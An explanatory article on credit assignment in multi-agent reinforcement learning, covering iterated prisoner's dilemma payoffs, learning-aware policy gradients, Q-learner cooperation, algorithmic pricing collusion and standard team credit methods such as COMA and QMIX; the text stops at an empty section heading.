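# Credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning when rewards depend on other agents' learning

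## Background: social dilemmas, policy gradients and agents that learn together

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Credit assignment determines how much each past action contributed to later rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. If the other agents are learning too, an action also becomes part of the experience they learn from, so it can change how they behave in later games. Most research on crediting actions for that effect uses a handful of small games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good.

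An agent's co-players are the other agents in the game. Much of the literature calls them "opponents", even in games where the players' interests partly agree. An episode is one complete play of the game, and agents update their parameters only between episodes.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

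| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Every payoff in the table follows from the rule that a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player receives 2. Two cooperators therefore each gain 1 overall. If only one player cooperates, that player loses 1 and the defector gains 2. Evolutionary biologists call a game of this form a donation game, and Nowak (2026) treats it as a simplified prisoner's dilemma in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*.

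Defecting saves a player the payment of 1, whatever the co-player does. Both players therefore have reason to defect, but if both do, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get by both cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a general definition that requires only an ordering of the payoffs: the lone defector does best, then two cooperators, then two defectors, and the lone cooperator does worst. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy, and the outcome need not be good for anyone.

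In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The usual model gives each player a memory-one policy, which looks back a single round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, CC, CD, DC and DD (own action first). Always defecting is a policy of five zeros. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last action, is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Some papers put player 1's action first for both players, in which case a second player following tit-for-tat cooperates after CC and CD. A one-round memory is less restrictive than it looks, because William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player with a good memory-one strategy can effectively force the whole game to be played as a memory-one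 game. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites this result as the reason for using such policies.

Future rewards are weighted by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every round of delay. It can also be read as the probability that the game continues for another round. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 1 in every round, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). Permanent defection earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. A single defection followed by a return to cooperation earns 2 and then −1, in place of 1 and 1. With these payoffs, no deviation earns more than steady cooperation once γ is at least ½, so two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium and each earns 1 per round. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at 0 per round, because cooperating against an unconditional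 defector only loses 1 each time.

These are two equilibria out of infinitely many. Folk theorems show that almost any division of the gains, even a very lopsided one, can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about the future and both get more than they would from mutual defection. Extortion policies also lead to unequal divisions, because the co-player does best to cooperate even though the extorter takes the larger share. So we learn little about an algorithm from the fact that its agents converged to an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues list equilibrium selection, the problem of reaching a good equilibrium and not just any, as one of the two basic difficulties of learning in such games.

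### Other games and other payoff scales

The prisoner's dilemma gives players two separate reasons to defect, and each appears alone in other games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues call them greed and fear in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Greed is present when defecting against a cooperator yields a higher reward than cooperating with one, and fear is present when defecting against a defector yields a higher reward than cooperating with one.

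Chicken involves greed but not fear. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight while the other swerves brings a small gain, but a crash is terrible for both. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, each with one driver swerving, and each player prefers the one where the other swerves. In Stag Hunt, the problem is fear rather than greed. Hunting the stag gives the highest reward, but only if both players do it, while hunting the hare gives a smaller, safer reward. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and players may fail to reach the better one because they lack confidence in each other.

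In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is not a social dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. Researchers use the iterated version to test whether a method can gain an advantage when cooperation benefits neither player.

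Payoff scales differ from paper to paper, which makes results look less comparable than they are. Foerster and colleagues use −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, −3 for a lone cooperator and 0 for a lone defector, and many later papers report results on that scale, including *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022). This is the game in the table above with 2 subtracted from every payoff, so the incentives are identical, and adding 2 to a reported average per round converts it to the table's scale. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) train small language models on these games in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, but no such shift can convert their payoffs. Their cooperator gives up 1 to give the co-player 3, so cooperation produces a larger benefit relative to what the cooperator gives up.

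| Game | Used by | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Meulemans and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Foerster and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Chicken (cooperate = swerve) | Lu and colleagues | 0 | −1 | 1 | −100 |
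| Chicken (cooperate = swerve) | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Stag Hunt (cooperate = stag) | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Cooperation is a single move in a matrix game, but it takes many moves in sequence in two grid-world games, which are closer to most uses of reinforcement learning. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced one of them, the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid where coins of either colour appear one at a time. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Leaving such a coin therefore means giving up 1 to spare the other player a loss of 2, much the same trade as in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players pick up every coin they can, they average 0. Cooperation is usually measured by the share of coins that match the colour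 of the player who picked them up, which is about half when players ignore colour.

CleanUp is a game about a shared resource. In the five-player version of Hughes and colleagues, players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water. Every episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow until someone cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and takes time away from collecting apples, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the others. Meulemans and colleagues use a simplified two-player version in which a player can also "zap" the other, freezing it for a number of steps.

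### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its parameters, written θ, may be the five numbers of a memory-one player or the billions of weights in a neural network. The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted by γ. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the state's value, so a positive advantage means the action was better than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

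Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly. The agent plays some episodes, then changes θ so that actions followed by high returns become more likely and actions followed by low returns become less likely. If J is the expected return of an episode, the direction of steepest improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\left(\sum_{l=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,l-t}r_l-b(s_t)\right)\right]$$

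Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action $a_t$ that the agent took in state $s_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that moves the parameters to make that action more likely. The bracket on the right scales this move. It is the return that followed the action minus a baseline $b$ that depends only on the state. The baseline reduces the gradient's noise without changing its average. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value and use that estimate as the baseline, so the bracket becomes an estimate of the action's advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, also limits how far one update can move the policy.

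The formula can be applied to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent cooperates with probability p and its one parameter is the log-odds of cooperating. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the co-player does, so the gradient is −p(1 − p) and every update lowers p.

The inner sum in the formula stops at T, the last step of the episode, so it credits an action only with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. This is trajectory-based credit. In the iterated game, it captures a co-player's reactions within the episode. For example, if the co-player plays tit-for-tat, the punishment for a defection arrives in the next round and counts against the defection.

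In practice an agent estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a set of episodes played in parallel with the same policies. Foerster and colleagues use batches of 4,000 when they train from samples. For memory-one policies in a matrix game, one can calculate the gradient exactly, without sampling. The two players' policies determine the probability of each of the four outcomes given the previous one, and these transition probabilities are enough to calculate both players' expected returns and their gradients. Many published results on the iterated prisoner's dilemma use exact gradients. They show how a learning rule behaves when it has perfect information about the payoffs, but a method that works under those conditions can still fail on noisy samples.

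### Which action, and which agent

Researchers usually divide credit assignment into two problems. The first, temporal credit assignment, is to work out which past action caused a reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the only reward comes at the end but is hardly due to the last move alone. The basic policy gradient credits each action with all the rewards that follow it in the episode. This credit is right on average but noisy, because many later rewards depend mainly on later actions. Other methods, such as Q-learning, credit an action with its immediate reward plus a learned estimate of later rewards, which reduces the noise but introduces some error.

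Structural credit assignment is the problem of determining which agent caused a reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents who collect resources for a shared reward. When one walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, the shared reward rises and the first agent learns to walk away from resources. The problem gets harder as the team grows, because each agent's contribution becomes a smaller part of a reward that all the other agents also affect.

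The distinction between temporal and structural credit assignment is partly a convention. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer show that one agent acting over many steps can be rewritten as many agents acting once each, one for every state the original agent might visit. Structural credit assignment ordinarily means dividing a reward among agents whose policies are given, without considering how those policies came about. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses "structural" for assigning credit to the individual parameters of a neural network. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) extend the term to a task in which an agent's reward depends on how far its co-player's policy has developed.

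### Naive learners and non-stationarity

A naive learner improves its own return while treating its co-players as fixed. If $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ is player 1's expected return as a function of both players' parameters, a naive player 1 repeats the update

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

where δ is the step size. The gradient is taken with respect to the player's own parameters only, and $\theta^2$ enters as a constant. "Naive" describes this assumption and has nothing to do with how capable the agent is. The naive learners of Garcia Segura and colleagues are language models with two billion parameters, which read a description of the game and the last round's moves, answer with a single token, and update by PPO between episodes of 20 rounds. Most standard reinforcement learning agents are naive learners when someone puts them in a game with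 other learners, and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma they usually end up defecting.

The assumption is false whenever the co-players learn. Even if the rules of the game never change, from one agent's point of view the same action in the same state leads to different results over time, because the co-players respond differently. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the best answer to a player who always chooses rock, but not after that player has learned to choose scissors. As its co-players update, an agent's past experience goes out of date, and so do the value estimates based on it.

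The target moves partly because of what the agent itself does. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent's actions enter the histories from which its co-players compute their updates, so the agent has some influence over how they change. The naive update has no term for this influence, and adapting faster would not account for it.

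## How an action pays off through another agent's learning, and why trajectory-based credit misses it

A two-round game can show this influence in numbers. In each round, each player can help the other, which lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Agent B helps in round 1 with probability p and never helps in round 2. Agent A never helps in round 1. In round 2, A helps with probability k if B helped in round 1, and otherwise does not help. B learns only p, and A learns only k. Rewards are not discounted.

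If B helps, A receives 2 and then pays 1 with probability k, while B pays 1 and gets 2 back with probability k. The expected returns per episode are therefore

$$V^A=p\,(2-k),\qquad V^B=p\,(2k-1)$$

With p and k both at 1, each agent earns 1. With p at 0, both earn nothing.

Trajectory-based credit works well for B. B helps in round 1 and A responds in round 2 of the same episode, so the credit for B's help includes A's response. B's gradient is 2k − 1, so B learns to help if A returns more than half of the favours. Because A acts last, only the cost follows its help within the episode, and the derivative of A's return with respect to k is −p. With p = 0.5, the gradient is −0.5 at every value of k, so A learns not to reciprocate.

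Now suppose B learns between episodes by taking a gradient step of size 0.2, so that its next p is p + 0.2(2k − 1). If A stays at k = 0, B's p drops from 0.5 to 0.3. If A raises k only in the first episode, B's next p is 0.3 + 0.4k. In the second episode A is back at k = 0 and earns 2 for every unit of p, so each unit of k in the first episode adds 0.8 to A's reward in the second. Subtracting the 0.5 that A loses in the first episode leaves a two-episode effect of +0.3 per unit of k. B's second update lowers p by another 0.2 whatever A did in the first episode, so the extra 0.4 remains in the third episode and earns A another 0.8. The three-episode effect is +1.1.

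All of these quantities are linear in k, so comparing k = 0 with k = 1 in the first episode gives the same differences:

| Episode | p if A never reciprocates | A's return | p if A reciprocates in episode 1 only | A's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Total | | 1.8 | | 2.9 | +1.1 |

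If A reciprocates only in the first episode, this delays B's decline, but p still reaches 0 a few episodes later. If A reciprocates every time, p climbs to 1 and A earns 1 per episode from then on. A could do better with k = 0.6, which is just enough to keep B's gradient positive. B's p then rises slowly to 1, after which A earns 1.4 per episode and B only 0.2. This small extortion policy shows that taking account of a co-player's learning does not always lead to a fair result.

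If both agents follow their trajectory gradients, even a promising start ends badly. Suppose k starts at 0.9 and p at 0.5, and both agents use a step size of 0.2. Over the first four updates, p climbs to 0.85. But A's gradient is −p, so k falls faster the more B helps. After those four updates, k is down to 0.34 and B's gradient has turned negative. After ten updates, both k and p are 0.

### The direct and the learning-mediated parts of the gradient

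The same calculation works for any pair of learners. Write θ^A and θ^B for the two agents' parameters in the current episode, and suppose B updates with step size η:

$$\tilde\theta^B=\theta^B+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^B}V^B(\theta^A,\theta^B)$$

A's return over this episode and the next is $V^A(\theta^A,\theta^B)+V^A(\tilde\theta^A,\tilde\theta^B)$, where $\tilde\theta^A$ are the parameters A will use next time. If only A's current parameters vary, the derivative of this sum is

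$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta^A}V^A(\theta^A,\theta^B)}_{\text{direct}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,\big[\nabla_{\theta^A}\nabla_{\theta^B}V^B(\theta^A,\theta^B)\big]\,\nabla_{\tilde\theta^B}V^A(\tilde\theta^A,\tilde\theta^B)}_{\text{learning-mediated}}$$

The direct part is the ordinary policy gradient. The learning-mediated part is a product of three factors. The first is the step size η, which sets how far B moves. The second is the matrix in square brackets, which has a row for each of A's parameters and a column for each of B's, and measures how much A's behaviour changes the direction in which B moves. The third is how much A gains when B's parameters change. In the two-round game the factors are 0.2, 2 and 2, which multiply to the 0.8 found above. Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adds a term of this kind to the naive update.

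With more episodes, each later update by B multiplies the earlier change in its parameters by $I+\eta\nabla^2_{\theta^B}V^B$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2_{\theta^B}V^B$ is the curvature of B's own return. In the two-round game, B's return is linear in p, so the factor is 1 and the change of 0.4 persists in full until p reaches 0 or 1. If B's return has a peak and B is climbing towards it, the factor is below 1 and the influence of a single episode fades, so A has to keep behaving in the same way to keep B where A wants it.

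The learning-mediated part is zero in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. If A cooperates with probability q and B with probability p, B's return is 2q − p. Its derivative with respect to p is −1 for every q, so the matrix in square brackets is zero. A's cooperation raises B's return by the same amount whether B cooperates or defects, so it doesn't change B's incentive to defect. A learning-aware agent would therefore defect here too. With other prisoner's dilemma payoffs the matrix may not be zero, but defection still earns B more whatever A does, so A can change only how quickly B stops cooperating. A can give B a reason to cooperate only if A's behaviour depends on what B did, as it does in the two-round game.

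### Three causes of failure

Using trajectory-based credit causes several separate problems for A, and an agent can avoid one of them but still have another.

**The return excludes rewards after the episode ends.** The 0.8 that A earns in the next episode therefore never enters A's gradient. This matters most for actions near the end of an episode, such as A's help in round 2, because they have little time to affect rewards before it ends.

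**Co-players are treated as fixed.** Even if A knows both return functions exactly and needs no samples, differentiating $V^A$ with $\theta^B$ held constant gives only the direct part of the gradient. More episodes, a better critic or less noise would only make A's estimate of −0.5 more precise. The error is in A's objective, which is its return against B's current policy.

**One episode is a small share of the data B learns from.** In the example, B updates after a single episode. If B instead learns from a minibatch of ten parallel episodes and A raises k in only one of them, B's next p rises by 0.04 per unit of k, a tenth of the earlier figure, and A gains 0.08 in each of the next ten episodes. The total gain is still 0.8, but most of it comes in parallel sequences other than the one in which A raised k. An agent that follows each sequence separately counts −0.5 + 0.08 = −0.42 and still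 learns not to reciprocate, even though it looks beyond the end of the episode. With batches of 4,000, the size Foerster and colleagues use, the gain per episode would be 0.0002, too small to detect amid the noise in individual returns. Meulemans and colleagues correct for this dilution by adding up an action's effects over the whole minibatch.

Raising the discount factor, a common response to short-sighted behaviour, does not help here because the discount factor only weights rewards within an episode and cannot bring in rewards from after its end. If round 2 is discounted by γ, A's gradient in the two-round game is −γp. With p = 0.5, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 changes the gradient from −0.45 to −0.5, which pushes A slightly harder away from reciprocating. B does benefit from a higher γ, since its return becomes p(2γk − 1), so a patient B responds more readily to an A that already returns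 favours, but this gives A no reason to return them.

Longer episodes have a similar problem. If an episode repeats the two-round game ten times, and B helps with the same probability p each time, A's trajectory gradient is −5 instead of −0.5. A would benefit from reciprocating within the episode if B's current policy already responded to it, for example by helping more often after A returned a favour. But B's parameters stay fixed until the episode ends, so A cannot learn from even a very long episode how B's policy would change.

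### Naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues made this problem well known by training pairs of naive learners on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. The learners had memory-one policies and exact gradients of their discounted returns. At the end of training, they averaged −1.98 per step across 50 runs, where mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation −1. Their learned policies defected regardless of what happened in the previous round. Naive learners that estimated their gradients from sampled episodes also averaged −1.98, while two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06.

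The experiment with exact gradients rules out gradient noise, a final round, and the lack of a better equilibrium (mutual tit-for-tat was one) as explanations for the result. The remaining explanation is that each learner treated the other as fixed. If both players start by cooperating half the time regardless of what happened before, neither has a reason to cooperate, since defecting earns 1 more and doesn't reduce later rewards. All four conditional probabilities of cooperating therefore fall. Either player could change this by reciprocating, but its own gradient gives it no credit for changing the other's incentives.

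Foerster and colleagues found the same behaviour in the Coin Game, where naive learners with recurrent neural networks picked up coins regardless of colour. In iterated matching pennies, which doesn't involve cooperation, naive learners with exact gradients did not settle on the equilibrium. They moved towards nearly deterministic policies, which a co-player can easily exploit, and their returns varied widely from run to run.

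Independent learners can cooperate, although these experiments are sometimes taken to show that they cannot. Foerster and colleagues wrote only that randomly initialised learners using exact gradients defect "with high probability", and a separate line of research has found cooperation among agents that are just as naive.

### Q-learners that reach cooperation

Most of that research uses Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, and after each step it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken:

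$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate, r the reward and s′ the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it explores by choosing at random. In a repeated game the state is typically what both players did in the last round. A Q-learner is still a naive learner, because this update has no term for the co-player's learning.

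*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can go from always defecting to a cooperative policy called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". Pavlov cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. The proof applies to self-play in which both players share one table of Q-value estimates, and it requires the initial estimates to be optimistic, meaning higher than the rewards justify.

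The proof without exploration has three stages. At first both players defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value. Their estimate for cooperating in that state started above this true value and does not change while neither player tries it, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two. Both players then cooperate in the same round because they use the same table. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls until it is also below the estimate for cooperating. From then on they cooperate in every round. Neither player ever cooperates alone, which would normally teach an agent not to cooperate.

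With a little exploration, the result still holds with high probability if α and ε are small enough. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, Bertrand and colleagues found no cooperation at ε = 0.2. They also trained a small neural network on the same game. It played a random co-player for 500 iterations, then played itself, and learned the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 iterations.

The payoffs matter at least as much as the algorithm. After a defection, two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. The defector gains in the first round, because a lone defector earns more than it would by cooperating, and loses in the next, because mutual defection earns less than mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues show that Pavlov can be stable only if the discount factor γ is greater than the ratio of this gain to this loss. In their experiments the ratio is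 1/8 and γ is 0.6. In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues use, the gain and the loss are both 1, so γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners reach Pavlov, but Pavlov is not an equilibrium in the game where naive policy-gradient learners are known to defect, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Sharing a table is a strong assumption, but cooperation does not depend entirely on it. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two separate learners using Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, in games with gain-to-loss ratios of ½ and ¼. When they removed all randomness from the learning process, at most 1.6% of starting points led to Pavlov with a learning rate of 1, and 40–50% did with small learning and exploration rates.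 When they put the randomness back, the share rose to more than 80%. They tentatively suggest that random fluctuations push learners out of all three equilibria, but out of Pavlov least often. Reaching that share took on the order of a million steps when the agents updated after every step, and about 100,000 when they learned from batches.

Some Q-learners cooperate even though they have no memory and so cannot reciprocate. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found this in a family of prisoner's dilemmas where defection is always the better choice, although their agents switched at random between cooperating and defecting. The learning-mediated part of the gradient can't explain this, because unconditional cooperation gives the co-player no reason to cooperate. The cooperation arises because each agent updates its estimate only for the action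 it has just taken, and the two agents' estimation errors are correlated because they learn from the same rounds. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports a proof that this kind of cooperation disappears if the agents update their estimates for all actions at once.

### Pricing algorithms and the dispute over punishment

Economists study the same question as algorithmic collusion, where cooperation between sellers harms customers. The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two simulated firms repeatedly chose among 15 prices, each using Q-learning with the last period's two prices as its state. They played one endless game, updated after every period, and explored less and less, towards zero. Learning counted as finished once neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000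 periods, which took about 850,000 periods on average at a typical setting.

Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, the firms ended up with 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over competitive pricing. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. The other firm cut its price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first firm's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases. Firms priced almost competitively when they had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, or when they cared little about the future. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and a gain of about 12% can arise just because the available prices do not include the exact competitive one.

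Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to reward high prices and punish low ones. If so, agents can learn reciprocity from trajectory-based credit alone, at least when the punishment falls within the same uninterrupted sequence of rewards.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this conclusion on 1,024 pairs of trained algorithms with learning switched off. They reproduced both the high prices and the response to a price cut, and a one-period cut was again unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But each firm's best possible plan against its partner's fixed strategy raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the pairs, at least one firm could have earned more by deviating. Most of the algorithms also failed to keep the cooperation of a partner that really would punish them. When the partner's strategy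 was to cooperate until the first price cut and then price competitively forever, 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four periods.

The firms' response can be interpreted in more than one way. Calvano and colleagues point out that after a small forced price cut, both firms cut their prices further before returning, which would be odd if the system were merely drifting back to rest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, as others had before them, that a forced price *increase* leads to the same fall in price. This does not rule out punishment, because a strict rule might punish any departure from the usual prices. But in 89% of their pairs, every possible combination of past prices led back to the same long-run prices, so we can infer little about the cause from prices returning after a cut.

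The best-deviation calculation is stronger evidence. If deterrence kept prices high, a firm should not gain from a well-planned deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead attribute the high prices to fading exploration, which leaves profitable deviations untried. Their main experiment used a fixed training length, so they also trained five pairs with the original stopping rule. The best deviation still gained 10.4% on average in these pairs.

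Algorithms more advanced than Q-learning may do better. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studied one such class and found that in some runs the algorithms learned collusive prices, with each strategy a best response to the other, much faster than in the experiment of Calvano and colleagues. The paper also notes that this cannot happen while a rival still sets prices at random, because a random rival punishes no one. In the two-round game, A faces much the same obstacle, since reciprocity increases its return within an episode only if the co-player already reacts to it.

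### Which conditions differ

The table compares the settings. The third column is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, divided by the loss when both defect instead of cooperating.

| Study | Learners | Gain-to-loss ratio | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | Two policy-gradient learners, exact gradients | 1 | 0.96 | Mutual defection, −1.98 per step |
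| Bertrand and colleagues | One Q-table in self-play, optimistic start | 1/8 | 0.6 | Pavlov, with proof |
| Barfuss and Meylahn | Two separate learners, little exploration | ½ or ¼ | 0.98–0.99 | Pavlov in over 80% of runs |
| Calvano and colleagues | Two separate Q-learners, fading exploration | Pricing game | 0.95 | 70–90% of the cartel's extra profit |

Apart from the payoffs, the main difference is probably how the policies change. A policy-gradient learner adjusts its probabilities gradually in whichever direction currently increases its expected reward, and from an unconditional policy that direction is always towards defection. A Q-learner switches its preferred action in a state abruptly, when its value estimate for another action becomes the highest. It can therefore reach a cooperative policy without passing through intermediate policies that would each have earned less reward. Whether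 it does so depends as much on luck and initial values as on incentives, which fits the results above, where optimistic starting estimates and random fluctuations were important.

Exploration is the condition most likely to fail in practice. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners with enough exploration did not collude, and notes that nobody has shown Q-learning to be particularly common in commercial pricing. The number of steps is another obstacle, since agents can play hundreds of thousands of rounds with the same partner in a simulation but rarely outside one.

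The cooperation that Q-learners reach in pricing games also depends on the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired firms from different training runs, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered over tens of thousands of further periods as the firms adapted to each other. With learning switched off, the gain does not recover, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that new pairs lost 80% of the original price increase over the competitive level.

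## Checking whether standard multi-agent credit methods are enough

Anyone training a group of agents will probably try the standard multi-agent credit assignment methods first. Researchers designed these methods for structural credit assignment in teams that share one reward. They estimate how much an agent contributes given its co-players' current behavior, but none of them estimates how an action changes the policy a co-player will have after its next update.

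Standard credit methods may be enough if one designer controls every agent's reward. Suppose both agents in the two-round game receive the sum of their returns, which is p(1 + k). Each agent then gains by raising its own probability of helping, and trajectory-based credit leads both to help every time. The learning-mediated effect still exists, but the agents learn to help without receiving credit for it.

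### What the standard methods compute

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) in a paper of the same name. COMA builds on an older idea, the difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if one agent had taken some default action instead. COMA replaces the default action with an average over the agent's own policy. It estimates the comparison with a centralised critic, a value network that sees the full state and every agent's action during training. The advantage of agent a is

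$$A^a(s,\mathbf u)=Q(s,\mathbf u)-\sum_{u'}\pi^a(u'\mid\tau^a)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf u^{-a},u')\big)$$

Here Q(s, **u**) is the expected return after the joint action **u**, $\mathbf u^{-a}$ are the co-players' actions, and $\tau^a$ is agent a's observations and actions so far. For example, an agent might choose with equal probability between two actions, one leading to a return of 8 and the other to 2. The average return is 5, so the advantage of the first action is 8 − 5 = 3. The co-players' actions are the same in both terms.

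Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the subtracted average, like any baseline, leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so COMA follows the ordinary policy gradient of the team's return with less noise. In a StarCraft battle with five marines on each side, COMA won 81% of games on average, compared with 71% for the same kind of critic with an ordinary baseline and about 60% for independent learners. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the comparison to tasks where different rewards require different levels of cooperation.

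Value decomposition splits the team's value into one value per agent. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) uses a sum, $Q_{tot}=\sum_a Q_a$, and each agent picks the action with the highest value of its own. This method (VDN) was a response to "lazy agents", which stop contributing while a teammate does the work. QMIX, described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), combines the values with a neural network instead. The network must satisfy $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_a\ge 0$, so a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's value. The agents' separate choices therefore form the joint action with the highest estimated team value.

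Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) is PPO with a centralised critic. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) use this critic only to reduce variance during training. They found that MAPPO performed about as well on StarCraft maps as independent PPO (IPPO), in which each critic receives only its own agent's observations.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected policy gradient once they have converged. Agents with a centralised critic are therefore still subject to action shadowing, where an action that belongs to the best joint outcome looks bad because the co-players rarely choose the matching actions. Suppose two agents share a reward of 10 if both choose X, −10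 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If the co-player chooses X one time in five, X earns −6 on average and the alternative earns −2, so the agent moves away from X. A centralised critic can learn that joint X is worth 10, but the policy gradient averages over the co-player's current behaviour. If the agent instead chose X more than a third of the time, the co-player's gradient would favour X. Learning-mediated effects can therefore matter even when the agents have identical interests.

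### The shared-key experiment

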